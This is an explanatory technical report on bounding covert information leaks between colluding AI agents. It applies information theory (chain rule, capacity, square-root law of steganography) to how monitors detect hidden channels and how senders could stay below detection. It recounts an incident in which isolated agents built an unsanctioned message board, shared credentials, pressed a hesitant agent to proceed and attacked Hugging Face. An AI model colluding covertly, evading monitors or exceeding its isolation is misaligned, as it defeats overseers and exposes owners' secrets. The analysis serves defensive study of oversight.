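# How small covert leaks add up over long exchanges between AI agents

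## What has to be bounded, and why the length of the exchange matters

A covert channel is a way of passing information that a system's designers did not intend. Computer scientists have studied such channels since the 1970s, when they worried that one program on a shared machine might leak data to another. The same concern now applies to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps, uses software tools and exchanges messages with other agents. Suppose one agent can read a password that a second agent must never learn. If the first agent wrote the password in a message, a filter might catch it. But the agent could instead let its wording or timing depend very slightly on the password, so that each message makes the password a little easier to guess without looking suspicious.

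The owner of the password cares about the total leaked over the whole exchange. A natural defence is to limit each message to some small fraction of a bit about the password. That may well be enough for a conversation of ten messages, but agents can exchange thousands, and the receiver can keep them all. Finding the total requires counting the messages and working out how the small leaks combine.

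### Sender, receiver, secret, monitor

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant that runs on a user's device, where it can open emails, documents and health records. The assistant hands a routine task to an agent in the cloud, which doesn't need anything else from those files. If an attacker has tampered with the assistant, or if the assistant colludes with the cloud agent, the assistant's messages could depend on whether a health record contains a particular diagnosis, and the cloud agent would still finish its task.

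The assistant is the sender and the cloud agent is the receiver. The secret is the information the sender holds and the receiver is not supposed to learn, here the diagnosis. An episode is one continuous run of the task from start to finish, however many messages it contains. The transcript is everything the receiver gets from the sender during an episode, in order, including arrival times and attached files if the receiver can see them. A monitor sits between the two. In the model of Pandey and colleagues, the monitor is passive. It reads every message but changes none, and it never learns which private record lay behind each one.

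The paper also compares the suspect sender with an "honest" one. The word is in quotation marks because ordinary messages about the task may already reveal something about the private records. A bound on leakage has to include what those messages reveal, whatever the sender's motive.

### Bits, and fractions of a bit

Someone flips a fair coin and covers it. Everyone else's uncertainty about the result is one bit. A perfectly reliable report removes all of it, and a report from a person who is only guessing removes none. Mutual information measures the cases in between: it is the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If S is the secret and Z the message,

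I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret beforehand and H(S|Z) is what remains, on average, after the receiver has seen the message.

For a fair coin and an informant who is right with probability a on both heads and tails, this comes to 1 − H(a), where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). An informant who is right 99% of the time supplies 0.92 bits per flip, one who is right 75% of the time supplies 0.19, and one who is right 55% of the time supplies 0.0072.

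With a fair coin, 1 − H(a) is the least information that can go with accuracy a, and it is exact only when the errors fall evenly between heads and tails. An informant who recognises one tails in ten with certainty and says "heads" the rest of the time is also right 55% of the time, but he supplies 0.052 bits per flip, about seven times what the formula gives, because his rare "tails" is always true. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), a paper on screening what agents send out, points out that the formula also goes wrong once a defence has closed a channel completely. A receiver who always answers "heads" has learnt nothing, but over a finite run of flips he will rarely be right exactly half the time, so the formula gives a tiny leak where there is none.

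A per-message bound is an upper limit on the bits about the secret that one message adds, given all earlier messages. Earlier messages matter because a second report adds nothing if it only copies the first, but may add a great deal if it explains how to read the first. The chain rule of information theory allows limits stated in this form to be summed to bound the total leak, which is not always valid for limits on each message taken alone.

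### From shared computers to language models

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program, or "service", on his own data and be sure that it leaked none of the data to the program's owner. A leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a faulty computation, which produces wrong answers. The service might write the data to a file that its owner can read, or encode it in the customer's bill. Lampson wrote that restricting the form of bills would cut the leak through billing to a few bits or tens of bits, but that reducing it to zero would take more far-reaching measures.

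Lampson's most awkward case was the service's effect on the machine's load, which another program can observe. That channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but information theory shows that suitable codes can send data through it reliably, however small the effect, as long as it is not zero. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for paths like this one, which nobody intended for communication. The broader definition that suits agents also includes content hidden in permitted messages.

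He described how to close such channels, and also what it might cost, since masking a program's behaviour can mean slowing it down or generating spurious disk accesses. For a customer who could accept some leakage there was a cheaper alternative, which was to bound the channel's capacity: the highest rate, in bits per use, at which it can carry information with vanishing error. (Official security criteria later put thresholds on such rates.)

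The next step came from arms control. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, recalls that schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban needed messages that the host country could read but not forge, and that these messages turned out to be able to carry content the host could not see. In 1984 he had recast this as a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden passes their letters only if he can read every word, so they need a way to hide messages in letters he reads. His first worked example carried one hidden bit per letter. The signature schemes he examined next could carry as much hidden content as open content.

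*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) studied the same situation among generative AI agents, two or more of which communicate without the others being able to tell. Lampson's service could leak through its bill and the processor load. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes agents as having an open-ended space of messages, timings and tool actions, all of which a capable model can reshape as it runs. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. With agents, the case is stronger for bounding how much the whole transcript can leak, rather than bounding only a list of known tricks.

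The steganalysis paper also adopts a principle from older work on hidden messages. A monitor detects a hidden channel by the difference between innocent and coordinated behaviour, and the sender can shrink that difference only by sending less. If so, a sender who wants to stay unnoticed has reason to leak slowly over a long exchange. This trade-off does not always hold. Pandey and colleagues construct a sender whose messages have exactly the expected distribution and still reveal a full private bit, so finding nothing unusual does not show that the leak is small.

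### A 128-bit key and 10,000 messages

For example, a sender holds a 128-bit key, made of 128 random zeros and ones, and sends the receiver 10,000 messages in one episode. Each message lets the receiver guess one fair bit about the key, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The guess is right 55% of the time, whether the bit is 0 or 1. The decoder advantage, which is how much more often the receiver guesses correctly than it would by chance, is five percentage points.

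The formula for the coin gives 0.0072 bits per message. If that figure also bounds what each message leaks, given everything sent before it, the whole transcript can leak at most about 72 bits. That leaves the receiver at least 56 bits short of the key on average. If the leak simply ruled out candidate keys, it would cut them from about 3 × 10³⁸ to about 7 × 10¹⁶, which would still take a long search, but a much shorter one. An owner told only that each message leaks less than a hundredth of a bit would probably not guess that more than half the key could leak.

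How much harm a leak of a given size can do depends on what the receiver already knows. One bit is enough to convey a yes/no decision if both sides know the question. Twenty bits can identify one item in a list of a million if both sides have the list. A randomly chosen 128-bit key takes all 128 bits, because the receiver has no shorter list of candidates to pick from.

| What the receiver learns | Bits | Fewest messages at 0.0072 bits each |
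|---|---|---|
| A yes/no decision | 1 | about 140 |
| One item out of a million | 20 | about 2,800 |
| A random eight-character password | 53 | about 7,300 |
| The full key | 128 | about 17,700 |

The password row assumes the 95 printable characters of an English keyboard. The last column gives the fewest messages that could reliably be enough under that bound. A real sender and receiver may need many more, depending on how well they combine the weak hints.

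Mutual information is also an average, so very different leaks can have the same value. A sender that reveals one bit of the key outright in about every 138th message, and nothing about the key in the rest, also leaks 0.0072 bits per message. After 10,000 messages, the receiver would know about 72 bits of the key with certainty. The bound on the total is the same in both cases, though the messages would look quite different to a monitor.

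### How long exchanges get

Exchanges on this scale do occur. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some found they could leave notes for one another in directory names on an internal server for software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this unsanctioned message board, and over 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 more or less ordinary messages, not counting files.

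The agents wrote to the board in open text. The first note asked for ideas about a task the agent could not solve, and when an agent found working Hugging Face credentials, it posted them outright. The board was a covert channel in the sense that nobody had intended the server to carry messages, but it carried whole sentences and files. The incident is therefore evidence about how much agents communicate, but not evidence that they leak secrets a fraction of a bit at a time.

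Even as evidence about volume, it needs some care, because 70,000 messages and files among 1,200 agents is fewer than 60 per agent, and Wijk and colleagues do not report that any pair exchanged 10,000. But a single reader of a shared board can collect what everyone has posted, so if many senders hold the same secret, all their messages count toward leaking it. At 0.0072 bits each, 70,000 messages could leak up to about 500 bits, or nearly four 128-bit keys. This total is hypothetical, since nobody has measured such a rate on that board.

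One episode from the board also shows how little information a message may need to carry. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that an agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The plan was already common knowledge, so the message had to convey only one bit besides the deadline.

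Relying on an alarm to keep such exchanges short would be unwise. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw message-board activity in late May, and responders linked suspicious traffic to an improvised board on 27 June. The leaders responsible for the response in early July still did not understand what the board meant, and agents built a new one within days of the clean-up. All of this happened even though the messages were readable. Long exchanges also happen with permission. OpenAI trains and deploys systems in which several agents discuss a shared task, and a monitor has no reason to cut those discussions off for length alone.

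To bound the total leakage, one first works out how it grows with the number of messages, then checks that the per-message bounds can be added. Putting a number on the bound requires measuring the leakage experimentally. With that measurement, one can set a leakage budget, limit what the agents remember between sessions, and keep a running total so that the exchange stops when the budget runs out.

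## How the amount transferred grows with the number of messages

A hint that is right 55% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, but thousands of such hints can settle a yes/no question. Suppose each message carries one hint about the same question. Out of 100 hints, the receiver can expect about 55 to be right, 5 more than an even split. Chance typically moves the count by about 5, so the receiver can't learn much from the surplus. Out of 10,000 hints, it can expect about 5,500 to be right, a surplus of 500, and chance typically moves that count by only about 50. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of messages n, while the effect of chance grows in proportion to √n.

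Mobile networks already use repetition to send data over very weak connections. *Channel Coding at Low Capacity* (Fereydounian, Jamali and colleagues, 2018) describes devices with such poor reception that each transmission can carry only about 0.03 bits. To compensate, the network standard allows up to 2,048 repetitions. The covert channel in the 128-bit key example carries 0.0072 bits per message, about a quarter as much.

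### The capacity of a weak channel

Information theorists call the channel in the example a binary symmetric channel, because errors are equally likely whichever bit goes in. If d is the decoder advantage, the formula for the coin gives a capacity of

C = 1 − H(½ + d).

H peaks at one full bit when d is zero. A curve is flat at its peak, so a small step away from it changes H by an amount that depends on d² rather than on d. The second derivative of H at the peak is −4/ln 2. Half of that, multiplied by d², gives H(½ + d) ≈ 1 − 2d²/ln 2, and therefore

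C ≈ 2d²/ln 2.

With d = 0.05 this comes to 0.0072 bits, and the exact value differs by less than a quarter of a percent.

The leak grows with the square of the advantage. At an advantage of one percentage point, 10,000 messages can carry about 3 bits. At five points they can carry about 72, and at ten points about 290. A defence that cuts the advantage from five points to one cuts the leak by a factor of 25. Squaring also magnifies measurement errors. If a tester reports five points and the true advantage is seven, the real leak is almost twice the leak implied by the reported figure.

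Fereydounian and colleagues give another description of the same channel, which I find clearer about where the information goes.

With d = 0.05, we can treat one message in ten as perfectly accurate and the other nine as pure noise. Pure noise matches the true bit half the time, so the receiver is right in 10% + 45% = 55% of cases. If the receiver knew which messages were accurate, it could read about 1,000 bits from 10,000 messages, but without knowing, it can read only 72.

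At 55% accuracy, each message leaks at least 0.0072 bits. If the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the maximum is 0.1 bits per message, which occurs when the receiver can tell the accurate messages from the noise.

### How many bits arrive intact

The simplest way to use a weak channel is to repeat one bit and let the receiver take a majority vote. For a 1% chance of error, the expected number of correct votes above half, dn, must be 2.33 times the standard deviation, which is about √n/2. Solving for n gives (2.33/(2d))², or about 540 messages when d is 0.05. At that rate, 10,000 messages can carry 18 bits this way.

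Each of those 18 bits has its own 1% chance of being wrong, so the receiver gets all of them right only about 83% of the time. To get a whole string right 99% of the time, the sender would have to repeat each bit about 1,000 times, so only 10 bits would fit.

Repetition wastes most of the channel's capacity. At capacity, 540 messages could carry almost four bits, but taking a majority vote over repeated copies recovers only one. Fereydounian and colleagues show that the fraction of capacity used falls towards zero as the number of repetitions grows, because the copies still carry only one bit between them.

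A sender can do better by encoding the whole string at once, so that each message depends on many of its bits. Shannon's limit for 10,000 messages is nC, or 72 bits. Codes come close to it only if the exchange is long enough. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, worked out how much a sender loses when it isn't. For the binary symmetric channel, their approximation is

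log₂ M ≈ nC − √(nV) · Q⁻¹(ε) + ½ log₂ n.

Here M is the number of different strings the sender can choose from, so log₂ M is the length of the string in bits. ε is the permitted chance of getting any part of the string wrong, and Q⁻¹(ε) is 2.33 when ε is 1%. V, the channel dispersion, measures how much the information delivered varies from one use of the channel to the next. In the example V is 0.0207, and the formula gives 72.3 − 33.5 + 6.6, which is about 45 bits. The 33.5 bits are subtracted as a margin against an unlucky run of wrong hints.

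Polyanskiy and colleagues found the approximation excellent beyond about 200 uses on a channel with an 11% error rate, but that channel is far better than this one. Fereydounian and colleagues warn that the approximation can be imprecise for capacities around 0.01 and exchanges of 1,000 to 10,000 uses, which is close to the example. Their formula for very weak channels gives about 49 bits, before a correction whose exact size they leave open. The sphere-packing bound sets a strict ceiling by limiting how many strings can have clearly separate sets of likely outputs. For 10,000 messages and 1% error, that ceiling is about 47 bits, so 45 is probably right to within a few bits.

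| Messages | Shannon's limit (bits) | Best code, 1% error (approximate bits) | Repetition, 1% error (approximate bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 72 | 45 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 720 | 625 | 75 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,200 | 6,900 | 590 |

The 1% in the table is the chance of any error in the whole string. The survey *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025) explains that the loss per message, relative to Shannon's limit, shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of messages. The best code therefore reaches about 63% of the limit at 10,000 messages and 95% at a million. Short tests are misleading in one respect, because a tenfold increase in messages, from 1,000 to 10,000, raises the reliable transfer far more than tenfold, from one or two bits to 45. Sending the full 128-bit key with a 1% chance of error would take about 24,000 messages, compared with the minimum of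 17,700 calculated from capacity alone.

At 100 messages, Shannon's limit is 0.72 bits, so no code can send one bit reliably. The exchange can still do harm. If all 100 messages hint at the same yes/no answer, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time, which may be enough for a receiver deciding whether to act.

A 1% error rate is also a strict standard. A receiver that can try a password, fail and wait for more messages loses little by being wrong. If it accepts a 10% chance of error, the same approximation gives about 60 bits in 10,000 messages.

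Knowing how the leak is spread is also more informative than knowing only its total in bits. Suppose the owner of the key knows only that the whole transcript leaks at most 72 bits on average. Fano's inequality, which relates information to error, then limits the receiver's chance of naming the full key to (72 + 1)/128, or 57%. A sender can nearly reach this limit by revealing the entire key in 56% of episodes and nothing in the others, which also leaks about 72 bits on average. If the owner knows instead that the 10,000 messages are separate hints, each right 55% of the time, the sphere-packing bound lowers this limit to about one in a thousand.

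### Measured query counts

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tested a similar relationship on language models. In their setting someone queries a model repeatedly to learn something hidden, and each reply leaks I bits about it on average. The number of queries needed for an error rate ε is, on their account,

N = log₂(1/ε)/I.

Halving the leak doubles the number of queries. Demanding fewer errors is comparatively cheap, since a tenfold reduction in ε adds only 3.3/I queries.

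The experiments covered three tasks and seven models, and varied how much of the model's output the querier could see: the reply alone, or the reply with the model's reasoning, its token probabilities or both. To estimate the leaked information, I, neural networks were trained under three objectives, each of which gives a lower bound on I, and the highest estimate was kept. The logarithm of the number of queries, N, was then plotted against the logarithm of I. If N is proportional to 1/I, the points should lie along a line with a slope of −1.

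For methods that adjusted each query to earlier replies, the average slopes for the seven models ran from −0.97 to −1.03. The number of queries ranged from about a thousand when only the reply was visible to a few dozen when the full reasoning was visible. Kaneko and Baldwin call all the adaptive slopes indistinguishable from −1. One of the 21 regressions, for DeepSeek-R1, gave a slope that differed from −1 at the 5% threshold (p = 0.039), but chance alone would produce about one such result.

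Methods that worked through a fixed set of queries didn't fit at all, with slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. They needed far more queries because they didn't use what earlier replies had revealed. An unskilled receiver can make a leaky channel look safe, so a bound has to allow for a skilled receiver.

The evidence supports the scaling better than the exact formula. Kaneko and Baldwin present N as a minimum, but for one fair bit at 0.0072 bits per message and 1% error, their formula gives about 920 messages, while a majority vote needs 540. A receiver that stops as soon as one answer is 23 votes ahead needs only about 225 on average. A fair bit has one bit of uncertainty, so resolving it shouldn't take log₂(100) = 6.6 bits of information. The formula is useful for predicting how the number of messages required changes when the leak rate halves or doubles, but not for certifying that an exchange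 is too short to leak an answer.

### What a monitor learns from the same messages

This section has so far ignored the risk that the sender will be noticed. A well-known result in steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary-looking ones, is that the total a sender can transfer while staying hidden grows only in proportion to √n. Evidence builds up for a monitor as well as for the receiver, so the sender must signal more weakly as the exchange gets longer.

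*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports an experimental test of how well four detection methods found hidden messages of different lengths in covers of different sizes. A cover is the innocent object that carries the message. The results closely followed a square-root law, so for the same risk of detection, a cover four times as large could hide only about twice as much.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved a version for radio signals in random noise, and the proof shows where the square root comes from. A monitor can raise a false alarm, with probability α, or miss a real transmission, with probability β. The sum α + β is 1 if the monitor ignores the evidence and guesses, and 0 if it is perfect. The best possible test brings the sum down to 1 − T, where T is the total variation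 distance, a measure of how far apart the distributions of normal and covert transcripts are.

T is at most √(nD/2), where D is the relative entropy per message, or the average evidence that one message gives the monitor. Over n independent messages, the evidence adds up to nD. When the signal is weak, D is proportional to the square of the signal's power, while the information that reaches the receiver is proportional to the power itself. If the sender cuts its power to a tenth, each message gives the receiver a tenth of the information and the monitor a hundredth of the evidence. To keep nD from growing, the sender has to make its power proportional to 1/√n. Each of the n messages then carries an amount of information proportional to 1/√n, so the total the receiver gets grows in proportion to √n.

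If we treat the messages in the running example as radio signals and assume that the receiver and the monitor face the same noise, D in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) is roughly the square of the leak per message. A leak of 0.0072 bits is 0.005 nats, so each message gives the monitor about 0.000025 nats of evidence. After 10,000 messages the total is only 0.25 nats and α + β is still at least 0.64, so the monitor performs poorly. After a million messages the total is 25 nats, and the best test is wrong less than once in a thousand.

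If the sender keeps α + β at 0.9 or higher, the same formulas give about 20 bits in 10,000 messages and about 200 in a million. The constant could be quite different for text written by agents, so these figures illustrate the growth and shouldn't be used as a bound.

Bash and colleagues also proved that if a sender tries to transmit an amount that grows faster than √n, then as the exchange lengthens, either the monitor almost surely detects the transmission or the receiver can't decode the message reliably. This holds however long the shared secret is.

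A channel with "zero covert capacity" can still leak information, because capacity is a rate per use. When the total number of bits grows as √n over n uses, the rate is √n divided by n, which tends to zero even as the total keeps rising. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) gives a capacity of zero in this sense for communication that must remain undetected. Such a channel can still leak a 128-bit key if there is no limit on the number of messages.

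### What the square-root law assumes

The monitor in the proof by Bash and colleagues knows exactly how normal noise behaves, and it knows how the sender constructs its signals, except for a secret codebook the sender shares with the receiver. Few monitors of AI agents know normal traffic that well, because what an agent writes depends on its task, its instructions and the messages it has just received. A monitor with a rough model of normal traffic may mistake a covert signal for an unusual task, and the sender could then send more than the law suggests.

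Bash and colleagues show that the sender can send an amount proportional to √n if it knows a lower limit on the noise the monitor faces. If it doesn't know such a limit, it can only be sure of sending an amount that grows more slowly than √n.

The lack of a shared codebook is poor protection against covert leaks. According to the review *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), the secret shared by sender and receiver needs a length of order √n on the standard discrete channels, and they need no secret if the receiver's channel is better than the monitor's. Two agents that run on the same model may also share much that a monitor lacks.

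Noise at the receiver also reduces the amount transferred. In classical steganography, the receiver sees the altered cover perfectly, so the sender can hide an amount of order √n · log n, slightly more than √n. In the radio problem, the sender has to use part of its signal to correct errors, which removes the log n factor.

The law holds well beyond the original radio model. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) notes that earlier work had established it for binary symmetric channels, the type in the running example, and extends the analysis to general additive noise. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* shows that even the constant stays the same when Gaussian noise is correlated from one channel use to the next. But *Low Probability of Detection Communication* gives an exception. In channels that work through the timing of a queue, a sender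 and receiver with a long enough secret key can communicate covertly at a steady rate. An owner who relies on the law therefore has to analyze the timing of messages as well as their text.

Steganographers call hiding perfect if it leaves the statistics of the cover unchanged, and imperfect otherwise. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that imperfect hiding is worth studying because neither side perfectly knows the source of a complex cover, such as digital media. The square root law fails when the sender leaves the distribution of messages exactly unchanged. The hidden amount can then grow linearly, as Ker (2017) notes for perfect systems in *The square root law of steganography*.

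### Linear, square-root or levelling off

If every message adds the same amount of new information, the total grows linearly. If the sender must stay hidden from a well-informed monitor, the total may grow no faster than the square root of the number of messages. The total can also level off, most simply because the sender has nothing new to reveal. For example, when a sender repeats one yes/no answer at 55% accuracy, the first 100 messages give the receiver about half a bit, the first 540 give 0.96 bits, and the next 9,460 together add the remaining 0.04.

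| Messages | Linear, 0.0072 bits each | Square-root, radio example with α + β ≥ 0.9 | One answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 bits | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| 10,000 | 72 bits | 20 bits | 1 bit |
| 100,000 | 720 bits | 65 bits | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 7,200 bits | 200 bits | 1 bit |

The linear column assumes a secret large enough to supply the bits. With a single 128-bit key, the total stops growing at 128 bits, because a receiver can't learn more about a secret than the secret contains. That limit rises if the sender keeps gaining access to new keys or records. The total can also level off because the receiver has limited memory. Some experiments have found that disclosure levels off, but this alone doesn't show which cause was responsible.

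The amount transferred grows with the square root of the number of messages only if the monitor combines its evidence over the entire exchange. Suppose it instead examines a million messages in 100 batches of 10,000 and discards its results after each batch. The sender in the radio example can then send about 20 bits per batch, or 2,000 in total, compared with about 200 if the monitor kept its evidence. Someone also has to stop the exchange when the evidence becomes strong, since detection alone doesn't prevent the next message from leaking. An owner who can't establish that both conditions hold should assume linear growth up to the size of the secret.

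## When per-message bounds may be added

The 72 bits in the example came from multiplying 0.0072 bits per message by 10,000 messages. This multiplication is valid if each message adds at most 0.0072 bits to what the receiver already has. If the bound only limits what each message reveals when read alone, the total can be far higher, and 128 messages can reveal almost the whole key.

### The chain rule

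Let S be the secret, Z₁, …, Zₙ the messages in order, and bₜ the per-message bound for message t, so that

I(S; Zₜ | Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁) ≤ bₜ.

The left side is the receiver's average uncertainty about the secret just before message t, minus its uncertainty just after. When we add these differences over the whole exchange, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end, which is the total leak:

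I(S; Z₁, …, Zₙ) = Σ I(S; Zₜ | Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁) ≤ b₁ + … + bₙ.

The proof doesn't depend on how the sender chooses its messages. The sender can change its method halfway through or react to the receiver's replies, as long as each bound bₜ still holds when the receiver's knowledge includes those replies.

*Residual-Information Generalization Bounds Under Selective Privacy* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) applies the rule to a learning algorithm that releases a series of updates, each of which may depend on the earlier ones. The total counts leakage through everything visible at each step, including diagnostics and control signals. Whatever the receiver later computes from the transcript adds nothing to the total, provided the receiver has no further access to the secret. The result assumes that the number of steps is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover stopping early in response to the data.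 An agent could choose when to stop sending based on the secret, so the end of the exchange has to count as a message too. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) gives the same sum for messages that a verifier has admitted.

Each bₜ is an average over possible histories, so a message may reveal nothing after most histories and a great deal after a few. An owner who can't accept that risk can use maximal leakage, which measures the largest factor by which an observation can multiply the chance of guessing anything about the secret. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves that these bounds also add if the bound on each later output holds for every possible earlier output. This stricter measure uses up the budget much faster. If each message gives a hint that raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 55%, a factor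 of 1.1 or 0.14 bits, the sum passes 128 bits after about 930 messages.

### Messages that reveal nothing alone

Suppose the secret S is one fair bit. The sender tosses a coin, sends the result R, and then sends R XOR S, which is 0 if R and S are equal and 1 if they differ. Neither message alone reveals anything about S, because R is independent of S, and R XOR S is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is. A receiver with both messages can determine S by comparing them.

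Zamani and colleagues use this example to rule out adding bounds on separate releases, because each release alone leaks zero bits but the two together leak one. Bounds that account for earlier messages give the right total, because R adds nothing and R XOR S, given R, adds one bit. A sender could likewise split S over 10,000 messages so that any 9,999 of them are noise, and a test that left out even one message would find no leak.

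Something similar can happen to the 128-bit key. Suppose each of 128 messages carries a different key bit, flipped with probability 45%. The receiver reads each bit correctly 55% of the time, and each message alone leaks 0.0072 bits. If the sender decides each flip separately, the 128 messages leak 0.92 bits in total. But if one random choice decides whether to flip all the bits, the receiver sees either the key or its exact opposite, and the messages leak 127 bits. A tester who measured accuracy one message at a time would report 55% in both cases.

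Per-message bounds add if the messages are independent of one another once the secret is known (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2020, *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*). Separate flips meet this condition, but a shared flip and the XOR pair do not. A language model usually writes each message with its earlier ones in context, so I wouldn't assume independence unless some mechanism enforces it.

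The receiver may also have one of the pieces before the exchange begins. Pandey and colleagues consider a sender and receiver that share fresh random key bits. In a balanced case, an auditor can't detect the leak even if it sees the true private record behind every message, because only someone with the key can recover the private bit from the messages. "Everything sent before" must therefore include whatever the receiver knew at the start.

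Adding per-message bounds can also fail because of how leakage is measured. Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 90% chance that the answer to a question is "no", and it gets a hint that is right 80% of the time. Even if the hint is "yes", "no" is still the better guess, so the receiver's accuracy stays at 90% and the decoder advantage is zero. Two independent hints of "yes" would change its guess, so getting two hints raises its accuracy to 92.8%. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives a similar example for g-leakage, a family of measures based on what an attacker stands to gain, in which one use of a channel leaks nothing but two uses on the same secret raise the attacker's expected gain by 8%. Mutual information avoids this problem because it counts about 0.10 bits for the receiver's first hint.

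### Matching the expected distribution

An owner cannot rule out leaks by checking that the messages have the distribution an honest sender would produce. Pandey and colleagues calculate how much a sender can leak while passing that check. In their example, the private record is a fair bit, and an honest sender uses one message two-thirds of the time and another one-third of the time. A sender that keeps these proportions can leak up to 0.459 bits by using the rarer message only when the bit is 1.

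With two rounds and a new bit in each, doubling that figure would give 0.918 bits. The true maximum is 1.394 bits if the sender sees both bits before writing, and 1.099 bits if it learns each bit only when its round begins.

This is consistent with the chain rule, because 0.459 bits is the most that one message can reveal about one bit, not a limit on what a later message can add to an earlier one. The sender that can't see ahead leaks 0.46 bits in its first message. Its second can leak 0.64, since it can also clear up what the first left uncertain about the first bit. A sender that sees both bits can reach its maximum with 0.60 bits in the first message and 0.79 in the second. In each case the amounts add up to the total, as the chain rule requires.

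Checking each round separately is even weaker. Two message bits that should be independent could always be equal, and each would look normal on its own. To catch this, the monitor has to compare whole transcripts. Even with only two possible messages per round, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts of 10,000 messages, too many for anyone to estimate their distribution from observation. A sender that matched this distribution exactly could still leak.

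### A fixed message format

Restricting the messages an agent can send puts a real bound on what it can leak. In an experiment by Pandey and colleagues, a small language model read synthetic incident records and wrote short messages to a receiver. The receiver needed each message only to identify one of 16 routes. The sender signaled a private bit through its choice among 16 candidate messages, and the receiver recovered that bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The researchers then put a gate between the agents that replaced each message with a standard string for its route, or with "reject" if it named no valid route. The original decoder's success rate fell to 49.95%.

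The gate also limits every other decoder, including one that shares a key with the sender. When the route is correct, the task alone determines the string, which reveals nothing else about the record, so only routing errors can carry extra information. The sender misrouted 115 of the 8,192 incidents, or 1.4%. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every route, the leak is at most twice the error rate, which is 0.028 bits per message, or 0.033 after allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence.

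The total leak this bound allows over 10,000 messages depends on the secret. If each message concerns a new record with a fresh private bit, and the sender remembers nothing from earlier records, the rounds are independent and the total leak is at most 280 bits out of 10,000.

If the bit is fixed, such as whether one patient has a particular diagnosis, the sum passes one bit after 36 messages and no longer limits what the receiver can learn. The per-message bound of 0.028 stops being valid even sooner, because it assumes that both values of the bit are still equally likely, and the receiver's odds shift as messages arrive. If a sender made errors only when the answer was "yes", the first error the receiver recognised would reveal the answer.

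For larger secrets, Pandey and colleagues have a looser bound of 0.163 bits per message, which covers everything in the record except the route. It limits how unpredictable the string can be once the route is known, so it still holds given earlier messages, as long as the error rate stays at 1.4%. These bounds can therefore be added, but the total reaches 128 bits after fewer than 800 messages and about 1,630 bits after 10,000. The 10,000-message total is also the safe figure for fresh bits if the sender can remember earlier records, because a later error could then reveal an earlier bit. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would reduce it to about 154 bits, which still exceeds the 128-bit key. These totals exclude anything the correct routes themselves reveal.

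### Agents in a pipeline

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study agents that work one after another. Agent i receives the previous agent's output, combines it with task inputs and its own secret Sᵢ, and passes on an output Oᵢ. Each output reveals at most εᵢ bits about that agent's own secret. For N agents, their theorem limits what the final output reveals about all the secrets together:

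I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ.

With five agents and the same ε for each, the limit is 31ε. Asif and Amiri conclude that early agents need the strictest control because later agents amplify their leaks.

The doubling seems to come from the proof rather than from the pipeline. Write Tᵢ for what output i reveals about the first i secrets together. By the chain rule,

Tᵢ = I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) + I(Oᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁ | Sᵢ).

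The first term is at most εᵢ. The second is at most Tᵢ₋₁, because agent i has no information about the earlier secrets beyond what the previous output revealed. Hence Tᵢ ≤ εᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁, and the final output reveals at most ε₁ + … + ε_N. For five agents, that is 5ε under the same assumptions.

Asif and Amiri's experiments don't confirm the doubling in the theorem. On medical questions, the estimated leakage in pipelines of one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, which they take as support for the theorem. But this figure is the average of what each agent reveals about its own secret, which the theorem takes as given. It also only about doubled, while the theorem's multiplier rises from 3 to 31 over the same range. Even so, training the agents to reveal less about their own secrets cut the estimates to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five.

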